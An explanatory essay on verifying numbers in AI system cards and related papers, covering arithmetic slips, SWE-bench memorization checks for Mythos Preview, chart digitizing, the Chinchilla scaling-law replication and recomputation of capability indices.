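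The GPT-5 post contains two arithmetic errors, neither of which makes the model look better. OpenAI multiplies 256 by 1,024 and gets 262,114, but the answer is 262,144. OpenAI also says that GPT-5's score of 88% on Aider polyglot, a code-editing test, cuts o3's error rate by a third. The post's table gives o3 a score of 79.6%, so the error rate fell from 20.4% to 12.0%, a cut of 41%.

Long cards repeat their results, which gives readers more to compare. In the May 2025 card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic summarised its tests of AI research ability and then described each one in detail:

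| Result | Summary | Detailed section |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, speeding up low-level code | About 74 times | 72.65 times |
| Sonnet 4, basic tests of a new compiler | 52.96% | 50.00% |
| Sonnet 4, training a four-legged robot in simulation | About 1, at the threshold | 0.35 |

Only the robot result could change how a reader sees the risk, because Anthropic had set its threshold at 1. According to the detailed section, an earlier version of Sonnet 4 had scored at the threshold. The other two mismatches may also come from mixing versions. Elsewhere in the same pages, Anthropic converts forecasting errors into scores with the formula exp(−error/30), and all four of the scores it prints are correct.

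Readers can check error bars against the sample size. Rearranging the standard error formula gives n = p(1 − p)/SE², so a score of 72% with a standard error of 2.0 points implies about 504 independent items. That standard error would be inconsistent with a 33-item test.

Small trials with people need more care, because each participant gets a graded score. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic asked groups of 8 to 10 people to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. *Primers • Claude 4* gives average scores of 25% ± 13% for people with only the internet and 63% ± 13% for people who also had Opus 4. It reports the ratio as 2.53, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Dividing 63 by 25 gives 2.52, and rounding can explain the difference.

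The ± could be either the spread among individuals or a 95% interval for each average. In the first case, a rough 95% interval for the ratio, with ten people per group, runs from 1.8 to 3.6. In the second, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.4. Both ranges include 2.8, so Anthropic was right that it could not rule out the higher risk level.

### Did Mythos Preview remember the answers?

It is harder to check whether a conclusion follows from its evidence, and one conclusion in the Mythos Preview card has drawn a detailed challenge. SWE-bench tasks and their original fixes come from public software projects, so a model may have read the fixes in training. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by 93.9% to 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, by 77.8% to 53.4% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, and by 87.3% to 77.8% on the multilingual version. Anthropic had to show that these gains didn't come only from memorizing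 more of the fixes.

Anthropic first had a Claude model compare every model-written fix with the original human one. This auditor estimated the probability that each fix was memorized, and Anthropic told it to discount any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A second, rule-based check looked for copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic removed the task for all models. It then recalculated the scores at every possible cut-off for the auditor's probability.

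Mythos Preview led at every cut-off. At the 0.7 cut-off, which removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, its lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

On SWE-bench Verified the full lead is 13.1 points, so the lead was still at least 9.6 points on the 85% to 92% of tasks left after the filter. The removed tasks can therefore account for no more than about 5 of the 13.1 points. Assuming the two checks caught every memorized answer, most of the gain is real.

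The challenge is a short simulation by kmdupr33, in *anthropic-error*. It generates 500 tasks, of which Opus solves 80%. Mythos solves the same tasks plus half of the rest, for a total of about 90%. For each extra task that Mythos solves, the code raises the memorization probability by 0.1 to 0.65, to represent a gain that comes entirely from memorization. In the resulting chart, as in Anthropic's, Mythos stays well ahead across most of the range of cut-offs. The simulated lead averages 10 points with no filter and 9.4 points at a cut-off of 0.7. If memorization alone can produce such a chart, Anthropic's chart isn't enough to rule out memorization as the source of Mythos's lead.

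However, the simulation removes each model's suspicious tasks from that model's score only, whereas Anthropic removed them from both models' scores. Mythos's suspicious tasks are disproportionately ones that Opus failed, so the simulation drops hard tasks from Mythos's score but keeps them in Opus's. When the tasks are removed from both scores, the simulated lead falls to about 4.5 points at 0.7 and to less than 1 point at 0.3. The simulated auditor also flags many more tasks than the real one, removing 28% of them at 0.7. If the gain had come entirely from memorization, it should have shrunk far more than it did in Anthropic's results, unless the auditor missed most of the memorized answers.

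The gain on SWE-bench Verified is about 65 tasks, and at least 40 of them remained after the filter for memorized answers. If memorization explained the whole gain, the filter must have missed roughly two-thirds of the memorized answers. It could have missed some, because a model can recall what a fix did without copying its text. OpenAI describes a task whose hidden tests required a parameter that the instructions never clearly asked for. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes, and an auditor looking for copied code could easily pass that answer.

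OpenAI's audit found 82 tasks with flaws that, in OpenAI's view, made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks in a typical run, so it must have passed more than 50 of the flawed ones. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.2's success on 31 nearly impossible tasks as a sign of contamination, and the same reasoning applies to Mythos Preview. But a model that is better at programming might also be better at guessing what a badly written test requires, and the totals alone don't show which explanation is right.

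In Anthropic's own chart, Mythos Preview's score stays level as the filter loosens while the older models' scores fall, which also points towards memorization. Anthropic concedes in the caption that this pattern fits Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder tasks. The posted simulation doesn't show the pattern until both models share a filter, because its Opus score otherwise stays near 80% at every cut-off.

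Anthropic also argues that Mythos Preview made similar gains on internal benchmarks that were never in any training data. This is the better argument, because a model cannot memorize a test it has not seen. But Anthropic gives no scores for those benchmarks alongside the argument, so readers cannot check it. The Mathematical Olympiad result is easier to assess. The 2026 contest took place after the model's training data ended, and Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.6. This shows a large improvement without memorization, though in mathematics rather than programming.

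Comparisons with other public benchmarks give evidence both for and against memorization. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that the model was a month or two ahead of the trend on many high-quality benchmarks and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, its largest lead. Either memorization or training focused on programming would produce that pattern. OpenAI also found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

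Anthropic first writes that memorization is "not a primary explanation" for the improvement, and later makes the stronger claim that memorization "does not explain" it. The evidence supports only the first claim, because the filtered scores don't rule out memorization having contributed several points.

### AI systems as checkers

Language models can search 300 pages for mismatched numbers, a task few people will take on. One found the reversed captions in the Mythos Preview card. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this kind of checking works on published AI research.

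Researchers built a checker from GPT-5. One copy read each paper and listed objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, faulty proofs, and tables that didn't match the text. A second copy reviewed the list and removed false alarms. Neither was supposed to comment on the writing or the choice of experiments. The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal, for less than 50 cents each.

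It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. At NeurIPS, one of the conferences, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Just over half of the mistakes were in mathematics, and 9.3% were in tables and figures, which matter most in a system card. One paper gave 500 optimization steps in the text and 1,000 in a table.

The researchers checked all 316 of the checker's flags in 60 of the papers by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Together these rates suggest about 6.5 real mistakes per paper, if natural mistakes are as hard to find as planted ones, which is a big assumption. The researchers chose the 60 papers from those where the checker had flagged something potentially serious, so its precision could differ on ordinary papers.

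Their own abstract contains a mistake of the kind they were looking for. It gives 75.8% as the share of identified mistakes for which the checker proposed a correct fix. The body of the paper reports that the checker proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and that 157 of those fixes were correct. So 75.8% is the share of proposed fixes that were correct (157 of 207), and the share of mistakes correctly fixed is 65.4% (157 of 240).

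Many false alarms came from converting pages into text. In one paper, the conversion lost a square root sign, so the checker reported the formula as wrong. In another, it lost the indentation that showed which lines of an algorithm belonged together. Unusual notation also caused false alarms. System cards have fewer formulas but many charts and tables that run across pages, so a shifted column might lead a checker to attach a score to the wrong model. Someone should compare each flag with the original page before accusing a laboratory of anything, which is not much work when about one flag in six is a false alarm.

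The GPT-5 checker missed four in ten planted mistakes, so a clean report from a checker is weaker evidence than a confirmed flag. It did worst on wrong cross-references, finding 53.8% of them. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models probably do better.

Better models won't detect a wrong number that is consistent with the text and tables around it. The mistaken 5% cheating rate in the original card for Opus 4 matched the caption under its table, so only someone with the underlying results could have known it was wrong.

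## How are numbers recovered from a published chart?

Some results in a system card appear only as bars or points on a chart, with no printed numbers to check. Digitizing recovers the values by measuring positions on the chart. Researchers doing a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, routinely use this method when they can't get the raw data. People outside Anthropic have read its capability index off a chart, and a group at Epoch AI used digitizing to find a fitting mistake in an influential AI paper.

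### From positions to values

Suppose Heron's makers publish a chart of its scores at several effort settings. The vertical axis shows the score. The horizontal axis shows how many tokens (fragments of words) Heron wrote per question, on a logarithmic scale.

The reader first finds two points with known values on each axis, usually tick marks. On the score axis, the 0% tick is at pixel row 620 and the 100% tick is at row 120, because image software counts rows from the top. Those two points fix the map from any pixel position p to a value v:

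v = v₁ + (p − p₁)(v₂ − v₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the positions of the two ticks, and v₁ and v₂ are their values. A point at row 260 is 360 pixels above the 0% tick, out of 500, so the score is 72.0%.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the token axis needs a different map:

v = v₁ × (v₂ / v₁)^((p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁))

If the ticks for 1,000 and 100,000 tokens on a logarithmic axis are at pixel columns 100 and 500, a point at column 340 is 60% of the way between them and represents about 15,850 tokens. A reader who used the linear formula by mistake would get 60,400. Checking a third tick would reveal the mistake, because the 10,000 tick is halfway between the other two, where a linear axis would show 50,500.

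Next, the reader marks the centre of each point or the top of each bar, always in the same way. A second reader then repeats the procedure, including the choice of ticks, without seeing the first reader's numbers. The two readers should report the difference between their readings, because it is the only direct evidence of how much the result depends on who measured it.

Medical researchers already have two people read the same charts. For *Quercetin exhibits multi-target anti-allergic effects in animal models*, two researchers digitized each graph separately, using at least three axis points, and compared their readings with any numbers printed in the original articles. Across 240 pairs of readings, the two researchers' agreement was 0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For *A computer vision-based approach for automatically extracting data*, two reviewers measured 28 bar charts from trials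 of treatments for an eye disease. The team averaged their readings and used the averages as the standard for judging an automatic chart reader.

Agreement between readers doesn't rule out a shared mistake. For example, two people who both overlook that an axis is logarithmic will record nearly the same wrong values.

### Drawings and screenshots

A vector graphic is a list of drawing instructions, such as "put a blue circle at this position". Plotting software often saves charts this way, and they can stay in that form inside a PDF. A program can then read the points' coordinates directly from the file instead of estimating them by eye. If Heron's score axis is 300 units long and the file stores positions to two decimal places, rounding shifts a score by less than 0.002 points, which is far less than one question is worth. The reader can therefore work out exactly how many questions Heron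 got right.

A screenshot records only a grid of coloured pixels. Software smooths the edges of shapes by blurring them, and image compression adds more blur, so the top of a bar may be spread over two or three rows of pixels. Enlarging the screenshot makes the pixels bigger without adding information. Zooming in on the original chart is an easy way to tell whether it is a vector graphic, since vector lines stay sharp.

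### How large is the error?

If a reader misplaces a point by e pixels, the error is

linear axis: error in v = e × |v₂ − v₁| / |p₂ − p₁|

logarithmic axis: error in v, as a fraction of v ≈ e × ln(v₂ / v₁) / |p₂ − p₁|, for v₂ greater than v₁

A one-pixel error is the same number of units anywhere on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis it is the same percentage, which means more units at the high end. On Heron's token axis, one pixel is worth about 12 tokens near the 1,000 mark and about 1,150 near the 100,000 mark.

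The reader can also misplace the ticks. If the point and both ticks have independent errors of typical size e, the combined error is the figure above multiplied by √(1 + (1 − f)² + f²), where f is the point's position as a fraction of the distance between the ticks.

| | Score axis | Token axis |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Linear | Logarithmic |
| Ticks used | 0% and 100%, 500 pixels apart | 1,000 and 100,000, 400 pixels apart |
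| Reading | 72.0% | 15,850 tokens |
| Point misplaced by one pixel | 0.20 points | 1.2%, or about 180 tokens |
| Typical one-pixel errors in point and ticks | 0.25 points | 1.4%, or about 225 tokens |

The ticks should be as far apart as possible. If the reader had calibrated the score axis with the 0% and 20% ticks, which are only 100 pixels apart, the combined error at 72% would be 0.9 points instead of 0.25.

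On a small test, knowing the number of items can remove the error from reading a chart, but only if the score comes from a single run. Possible scores on a 33-item test are about 3 points apart, so a bar that measures 72.4% must stand for 24 correct answers, or 72.7%.

### Accuracy in practice

Researchers have tested digitizing tools on charts whose true values they knew. *Contextualizing the biological relevance of standardized high‐resolution respirometry to assess mitochondrial function* used WebPlotDigitizer, a popular free tool, to read 80 values from its authors' earlier publications. The readings differed from the real measurements by 0.85% on average. *Recurrence Kinetics after Laparoscopic Versus Open Surgery in Colon Cancer* checked a different tool on the graphs it needed and found a largest error of 0.69%. *Meta-Analytic Methodology for Basic Research* describes a test on artificial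 charts with randomly placed points and randomly sized markers, in which the extracted values closely matched the true ones.

A relative error of 0.85% in reading a score of 72% from a chart is about 0.6 points. That is precise enough to show that OpenAI put the wrong label on GPT-5's deception bar, but the error in Anthropic's MMMU-Pro score is far too small to detect this way unless the chart is a vector graphic.

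Correlations overstate the accuracy of digitized readings. The respirometry team reports an R² of 0.9998, but R² would be 1 even if every reading were 10% too high. Such an error would change the slope of the line relating the readings to the true values. The slope's 95% confidence interval, 0.9926 to 0.9987, excludes 1, so the readings probably had a small scaling error, which slightly misplaced ticks could cause.

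These teams also had good reason to be careful, so other people's readings may be less accurate. Ivimey-Cook, Noble and colleagues (2023) warn in *Advice for improving the reproducibility of data extraction in meta-analysis* that data extraction is less transparent and reproducible than the rest of meta-analysis. Anyone who accuses a laboratory of an error based on a digitized chart should publish the image, the axis ticks and the marked positions so that others can repeat the measurement.

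### The Chinchilla replication

In 2022, DeepMind researchers studied how best to spend a fixed amount of computing on training a language model. The more parameters (adjustable numbers) a model has, the less text it can be trained on with the same amount of computing. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They concluded that a model twice as large should have twice as much training text. They used that rule to build Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Their findings, known as scaling laws, informed Google's Gemini models and probably many others.

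DeepMind estimated the best balance in three ways. The third was to fit one equation to the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited number of each.

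The third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two implied roughly the 20 that DeepMind had used. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the third method's fit using data recovered from one of DeepMind's charts.

The paper's PDF was converted to SVG, a vector format that a program can read as text. Each dot on the chart was one trained model. Its horizontal position gave the compute used to train it, its vertical position gave the number of parameters, and its colour gave the loss. A program extracted the position and colour of every dot. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a dot's position also determines D.

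The vertical axis had labels but no tick marks, so the researchers assumed that the middle of each label lined up with its value. To turn colours into losses, they read the chart's colour bar pixel by pixel and recorded the loss for each shade. The bar had 256 shades on a logarithmic scale from 2.00 to 5.00. Each shade therefore covers a 0.36% change in loss (ln(5/2)/256), which is 0.007 at the low end of the scale and 0.018 at the high end.

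The researchers recovered data for 245 models. They left five out of the main fit because those models had been trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and had unusually high losses. Including them didn't change the main conclusions.

| | DeepMind's fit | Refit to the digitized data | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
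| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

B changed the most, but its standard error is so large that the change could be due to chance. The changes in E and β are too large to be due to chance.

Rounding caused most of the poor fit. DeepMind's paper gives β as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found the more precise 0.2849 in comments in the paper's source file. Because β is the exponent on the number of training tokens, which is very large, even this small difference matters. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, rounding raises the last term of the equation by 13%, from about 0.30 to 0.34. That error of 0.04 is several times larger than the uncertainty from reading colours, so poor digitizing could not explain it. Using the unrounded values closed 87% of the gap in fit (measured by log-likelihood) between DeepMind's equation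 and the best-fitting one.

The rest of the gap had another cause, and one clue to it was the width of DeepMind's confidence intervals. The best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power a, where a = β/(α + β). DeepMind reported an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455, which is 0.001 wide. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times wider. Intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so DeepMind would have needed 50² = 2,500 times as many models as the 240 in the refit, or 600,000, but it probably had fewer than 500.

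(The replication paper contains a slip of its own here. It prints the multiplication as 240 × 2116 = 600,000, when the answer is about 508,000. The 2,116 is 46², and 46 is the ratio of the widths before rounding. Either total is absurdly high.)

The published values fail a simpler check too. DeepMind's unrounded α and β give a = 0.4565, which is outside its own interval.

After the first version of the replication appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of DeepMind's lead authors, explained that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. It stopped early because DeepMind had averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them up, which made the quantity it was minimizing hundreds of times smaller.

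The same fault produced the narrow intervals. DeepMind had used bootstrapping, which refits the equation to many random resamples of the data to see how much the answers vary. Each refit also stopped early, close to where it had started, so the answers hardly varied.

The correction supported DeepMind's main conclusion. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the refitted equation gives an optimum of about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the model DeepMind built. The third method now agrees with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the original analysis under various changes and also found the guidance robust. However, the corrected confidence intervals are much wider. For training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, the refit is consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

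The researchers could show from the chart alone that the published fit was wrong, but they needed DeepMind to explain the early stopping. The replication also depended on luck with the file format. With a blurry screenshot, they would have had to estimate each dot's colour by eye or from smeared pixels, and the loss values might have been too noisy to show that the fit was wrong.

### What digitizing cannot recover

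If an axis has no numbers, a reader can measure distances but can't convert them into values. The reader can still compare bars that start at zero on a linear scale, since a bar twice as tall represents twice the value. For points, the reader needs two known values to use in place of ticks. If the card's text gives scores for two of the models on the chart, the reader can calculate the others, assuming the axis is linear. The reader needs a third known score to check that assumption.

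Points can also cover other points. In a screenshot, the covered points are lost, and a reader who counts 40 dots can't tell that there were 43. A vector file usually still contains them as separate shapes. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of more than 400 models, so even a vector file may give only part of the data, and the missing part may not be a random sample.

Most charts show averages, and even careful measurement of an average can't recover the results for individual items. *Accumulation-depuration data collection in support of toxicokinetic modelling*, a database on how animals absorb chemicals, reports that most studies plotted only means with error bars, which could be standard deviations, standard errors or something else.

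The same researchers sometimes obtained the raw data and found that it didn't match the published plot. Even an accurate reading of a chart reproduces any errors in it. For example, digitizing the Mythos Preview charts with the reversed captions would have given correct values under the wrong names. Releasing the data behind each figure would deal with most of these problems.

### The Opus 4.8 token axis

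Readers can also use digitized values to redraw a chart. In the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic plotted the model's score on SWE-bench Pro at each effort setting against the average number of tokens it wrote per task. A critic objected to the logarithmic token axis and redrew the chart with a linear one.

Both versions of the chart show the same data, and changing the token axis doesn't alter any score, so the conclusions in Anthropic's caption hold for both. Opus 4.8 did best at the "extra-high" effort setting, did about as well at "maximum", and at its lowest setting matched the best result of the previous model, Opus 4.7. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly concluded from the chart that raising the effort setting makes up for roughly one generation of models.

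The choice of axis affects how many extra tokens the last few points of performance seem to require. Suppose Heron scores 60% with 5,000 tokens per question and gains 3 points each time the tokens double, reaching 72% at 80,000. On a logarithmic token axis, its scores form a straight line, which suggests steady progress. On a linear axis, the line rises steeply and then flattens, because the first 3-point gain takes 5,000 extra tokens and the last takes 40,000. The linear axis is more useful to a customer who pays by the token.

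A logarithmic axis suits values that span a wide range and questions about ratios, such as the effect of doubling the tokens. A linear axis would squeeze Heron's three lowest settings into the first quarter of the chart, where the differences between them would be hard to see. A logarithmic axis is the wrong choice for bar charts because it has no zero, so the height of a bar depends on where the designer chose to start the axis.

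Anthropic's chart isn't misleading in the way OpenAI's GPT-5 bars were. Anthropic was comparing effort settings across two models, which is a question about ratios, and it stated the scale in the caption. The critic's linear version is still useful to anyone deciding which setting to pay for. If "maximum" uses many more tokens than "extra-high", as the name implies, the linear chart makes it much easier to see that the extra spending brings almost no improvement.

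## How is a composite capability index recomputed?

A composite index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI publishes one of the best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), along with its data. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), and charted the results without printing most of the values.

Anthropic uses AECI to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI development. In its safety policy, Anthropic describes the threshold for this speedup as "compressing two years of progress into one". If Anthropic's models aren't improving faster than before, the company can be fairly sure that AI hasn't doubled the pace, but if they are, it has to work out why.

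### From scores to capability

Epoch's statistical model comes from item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b:

predicted score = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's items are closer to each other in difficulty.

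Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 145 should score 73%, and a model at 150 should score 88%. Reversing the formula turns a score p into a capability:

C = D + ln( p / (1 − p) ) / α

Heron's 72% on this benchmark implies a capability of 144.7. If Heron also scored 35% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, that score would imply 143.8. No single value fits both scores exactly, so the fitted capability falls between the two. In practice the difficulties and slopes are also unknown, so the fitting program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

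Most models have scores on only a few of the benchmarks. An Epoch dataset covering models up to September 2025 has 1,123 scores for 147 models on 39 benchmarks. A full table would have 5,733, so about 80% are missing. The program fits only the scores that exist.

The index can compare two models that took different tests, as long as results from other models connect those tests. In Epoch's data, Llama 2-7B scored 17% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPT-5 scored 87% on the much harder OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which helps the program estimate how much harder the second test is.

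Scores near 0% or 100% provide little information because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a one-point error in the score changes the estimated capability by 0.2 if the model scores 50%, but by 1.7 if it scores 97%. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made that model's AECI value especially uncertain.

### Two anchors

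The predicted scores depend only on α × (C − D), so they stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. The scores therefore can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Someone has to set both by convention, much as the freezing and boiling points of water once fixed the Celsius scale.

Epoch AI appears to use two models as anchors, fixing the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Both have exactly these scores in the 2025 dataset and in the values Epoch used in September 2026, although most other models' scores changed. They are also the only two models without a confidence interval in the later data. An anchor can't have one because its value is the same in every refit. Anthropic gives this as the reason the June Sonnet has no interval on Anthropic's chart.

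If θ is a model's capability on the program's arbitrary internal scale, then

C = 130 + 20 × (θ − θ_Sonnet) / (θ_GPT-5 − θ_Sonnet)

### The wrong Sonnet

Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and a better one in October. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with Epoch, reports that the version of the index published with Mythos Preview used the wrong one as an anchor, setting the October model to 130 instead of the June model. Anthropic's changelog of 8 April renamed the index but didn't mention the anchor. Anthropic had corrected the anchor by the Opus 4.7 card, published on 16 April. The consultant read AECI values off Anthropic's chart, and because they cover Opus 4.7, they probably come from the corrected version.

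Let d be the number of points by which the October Sonnet is ahead of the June Sonnet on the correct scale. The wrong scale moves a model at 130 + d down to 130 and leaves GPT-5 at 150. For every model,

C_wrong = 150 − k × (150 − C), where k = 20 / (20 − d)

The mistake multiplies each model's distance from 150, GPT-5's score, by k, so models better than GPT-5 score too high and weaker ones too low. If d is 2.7, k is about 1.16. A model that should be at 140 appears at 138.4, and one that should be at 160 appears at 161.6.

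Yearly slopes stretch by the same factor. If models improve by s₁ points a year before some date and s₂ points a year after it, the wrong scale gives ks₁ and ks₂. Dividing one by the other cancels k:

ks₂ / ks₁ = s₂ / s₁

Slopes from a least-squares fit also scale by the same factor as the data. The wrong anchor therefore distorted the levels and yearly slopes on Anthropic's chart but not the ratio of slopes, which Anthropic uses to detect acceleration.

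The error doesn't affect the consultant's own predictions either, whichever version of the chart the values came from. The consultant predicted METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For earlier models, the logarithm of the time horizon was almost perfectly linear in AECI, and extending the line gave 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. A linear fit gives the same prediction on either scale, as long as all the AECI values come from the same one.

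### Does the anchor explain the gentler trend?

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's models improved by 15.7 points a year up to Opus 4.6. In the Opus 4.7 card, nine days later, the rate was about 13.6. If the anchor accounts for the whole change, k is 15.7 / 13.6, or 1.154, and the October Sonnet would have to be about 2.7 points above the June one (d ≈ 2.7).

The gap is larger on Epoch's public index, at 3.6 points in the 2025 data and 4.3 in September 2026. With those gaps, correcting the anchor would have reduced the slope to 12.9 or 12.3, so the anchor error is more than large enough to explain the fall. Epoch's 90% interval for the October Sonnet runs from 129.85 to 138.73, so a gap of 2.7 is well within the uncertainty. Anthropic's different benchmarks could easily produce it.

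This explanation is likely but unproven. Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds a model, so the slope would have changed slightly anyway. The calculation also depends on GPT-5 being AECI's second anchor, but Anthropic names only the June Sonnet as an anchor in the Opus 5 card. If Anthropic fixes the size of a point some other way, the wrong Sonnet would have shifted every score equally and left the slopes unchanged. A second anchor is more likely, because Anthropic adapted Epoch's code.

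### The slope ratio

To test for acceleration, Anthropic keeps only the models that set a new high for the company. It chooses one of them as a breakpoint, fits a line to the scores on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It did this for each of the three models before Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the method, lists the slopes:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
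|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, so the choice of breakpoint determines whether the ratio is below, at or far above it. The ratio of 4.28 is the least reliable of the three because it depends on only two models, announced 61 days apart. If Mythos Preview's score were wrong by one point, the later slope would change by 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the same error would change the ratio by less than 0.2.

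Anthropic's error bars may also be too short. The company refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reported the range of the middle 95% of results. Any two of these samples share most of their benchmarks, so the refits resemble each other. For a simple average of n scores with variance σ², the variance between such refits is

σ² / (0.8n) − σ² / n = σ² / (4n)

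which is a quarter of the true variance, σ²/n. The error bars would then be half as long as they should be, unless Anthropic adjusted for this. The index isn't a simple average, but the effect should be similar. In the July card, the interval for Mythos 5 extends about 4 points either way, and doubling it gives 8. In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend. That lead may not be statistically significant on its own.

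### Eight points or eleven?

The AECI chart and the slope of 67.4 points a year don't seem to match. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates by eye that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Eight points in 61 days is 48 points a year, while a slope of 67.4 would need a jump of 11.3 points in that time. The paper notes the mismatch and raises the possibility that its estimate is off.

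The fitting method can't have turned 8 points into 11.3 if Anthropic fitted the two lines separately. The later line would then have only two data points, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and would pass exactly through both, with no averaging.

A misread chart doesn't explain this case well either. With a jump of 11.3 points over 61 days, the slope of 28.8 in the Opus 4.5 row is only possible if Opus 4.5 scored 0.3 points higher than Opus 4.6. In that case, Opus 4.6 would not have set a new high, and Anthropic would have excluded it.

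If Anthropic instead joined the two lines at the breakpoint, the later line starts from the height of the earlier line, not from Opus 4.6's own score. An 8-point jump could then give a slope of 67.4 if Opus 4.6 was 3.3 points above the earlier trend. But this conflicts with the Opus 4.7 card. Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points, at 13.6 points a year, is 0.43 years of progress. A ratio of 4.28 over 61 days would put it 0.55 years ahead. (Measuring the lead in years removes the effect of the anchor.)

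A shorter gap between the two models would fit better. An 8-point jump gives a slope of 67.4 if the gap is 43 days, and a lead of 0.43 years implies a gap of 47 days if the lines join. These gaps would put Mythos Preview on the chart between 20 and 24 March. Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February and announced it on 7 April, so it may have plotted a date between the two. This is a guess based on rounded numbers and one person's reading of a chart. Measuring the horizontal position of the Mythos Preview point would test it. The date matters because an 8-point jump over the full 61 days would make the ratio 3.05 instead of 4.28.

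### What outsiders can and can't recompute

Anthropic notes that anyone can apply its method to public scores. In Epoch's September data, eight Claude models set a new high for Anthropic between June 2024 and February 2026. A line through them rises 14.3 points a year, close to Anthropic's 13.6. Extending that line gives a public test of the models that came next:

| Model | Public ECI | Trend at release | Difference |
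|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 156.0 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 157.6 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 158.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 159.9 | +1.7 |

Anthropic found the same pattern with AECI. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the trend, while Opus 5 and the Mythos models were above it. Outsiders can't check Mythos Preview's score this way because Epoch's data doesn't include the model. Still, the close agreement makes it unlikely that Anthropic's choice of benchmarks created the jump.

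Epoch's data also suggests a less alarming interpretation of the jump. Across all companies, the best models have improved by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below that trend when it came out, and Fable 5 was 0.5 points above it. A company can move from slightly behind the trend to slightly ahead of it without AI speeding up anyone's research, though this doesn't rule out that AI played a part.

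Outsiders can't recompute AECI because Anthropic fitted it to hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data. Few benchmarks and models connect the internal and public scores, so AECI can't be reliably converted into ECI. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty in AECI, and outsiders can't test the effect of changing it.

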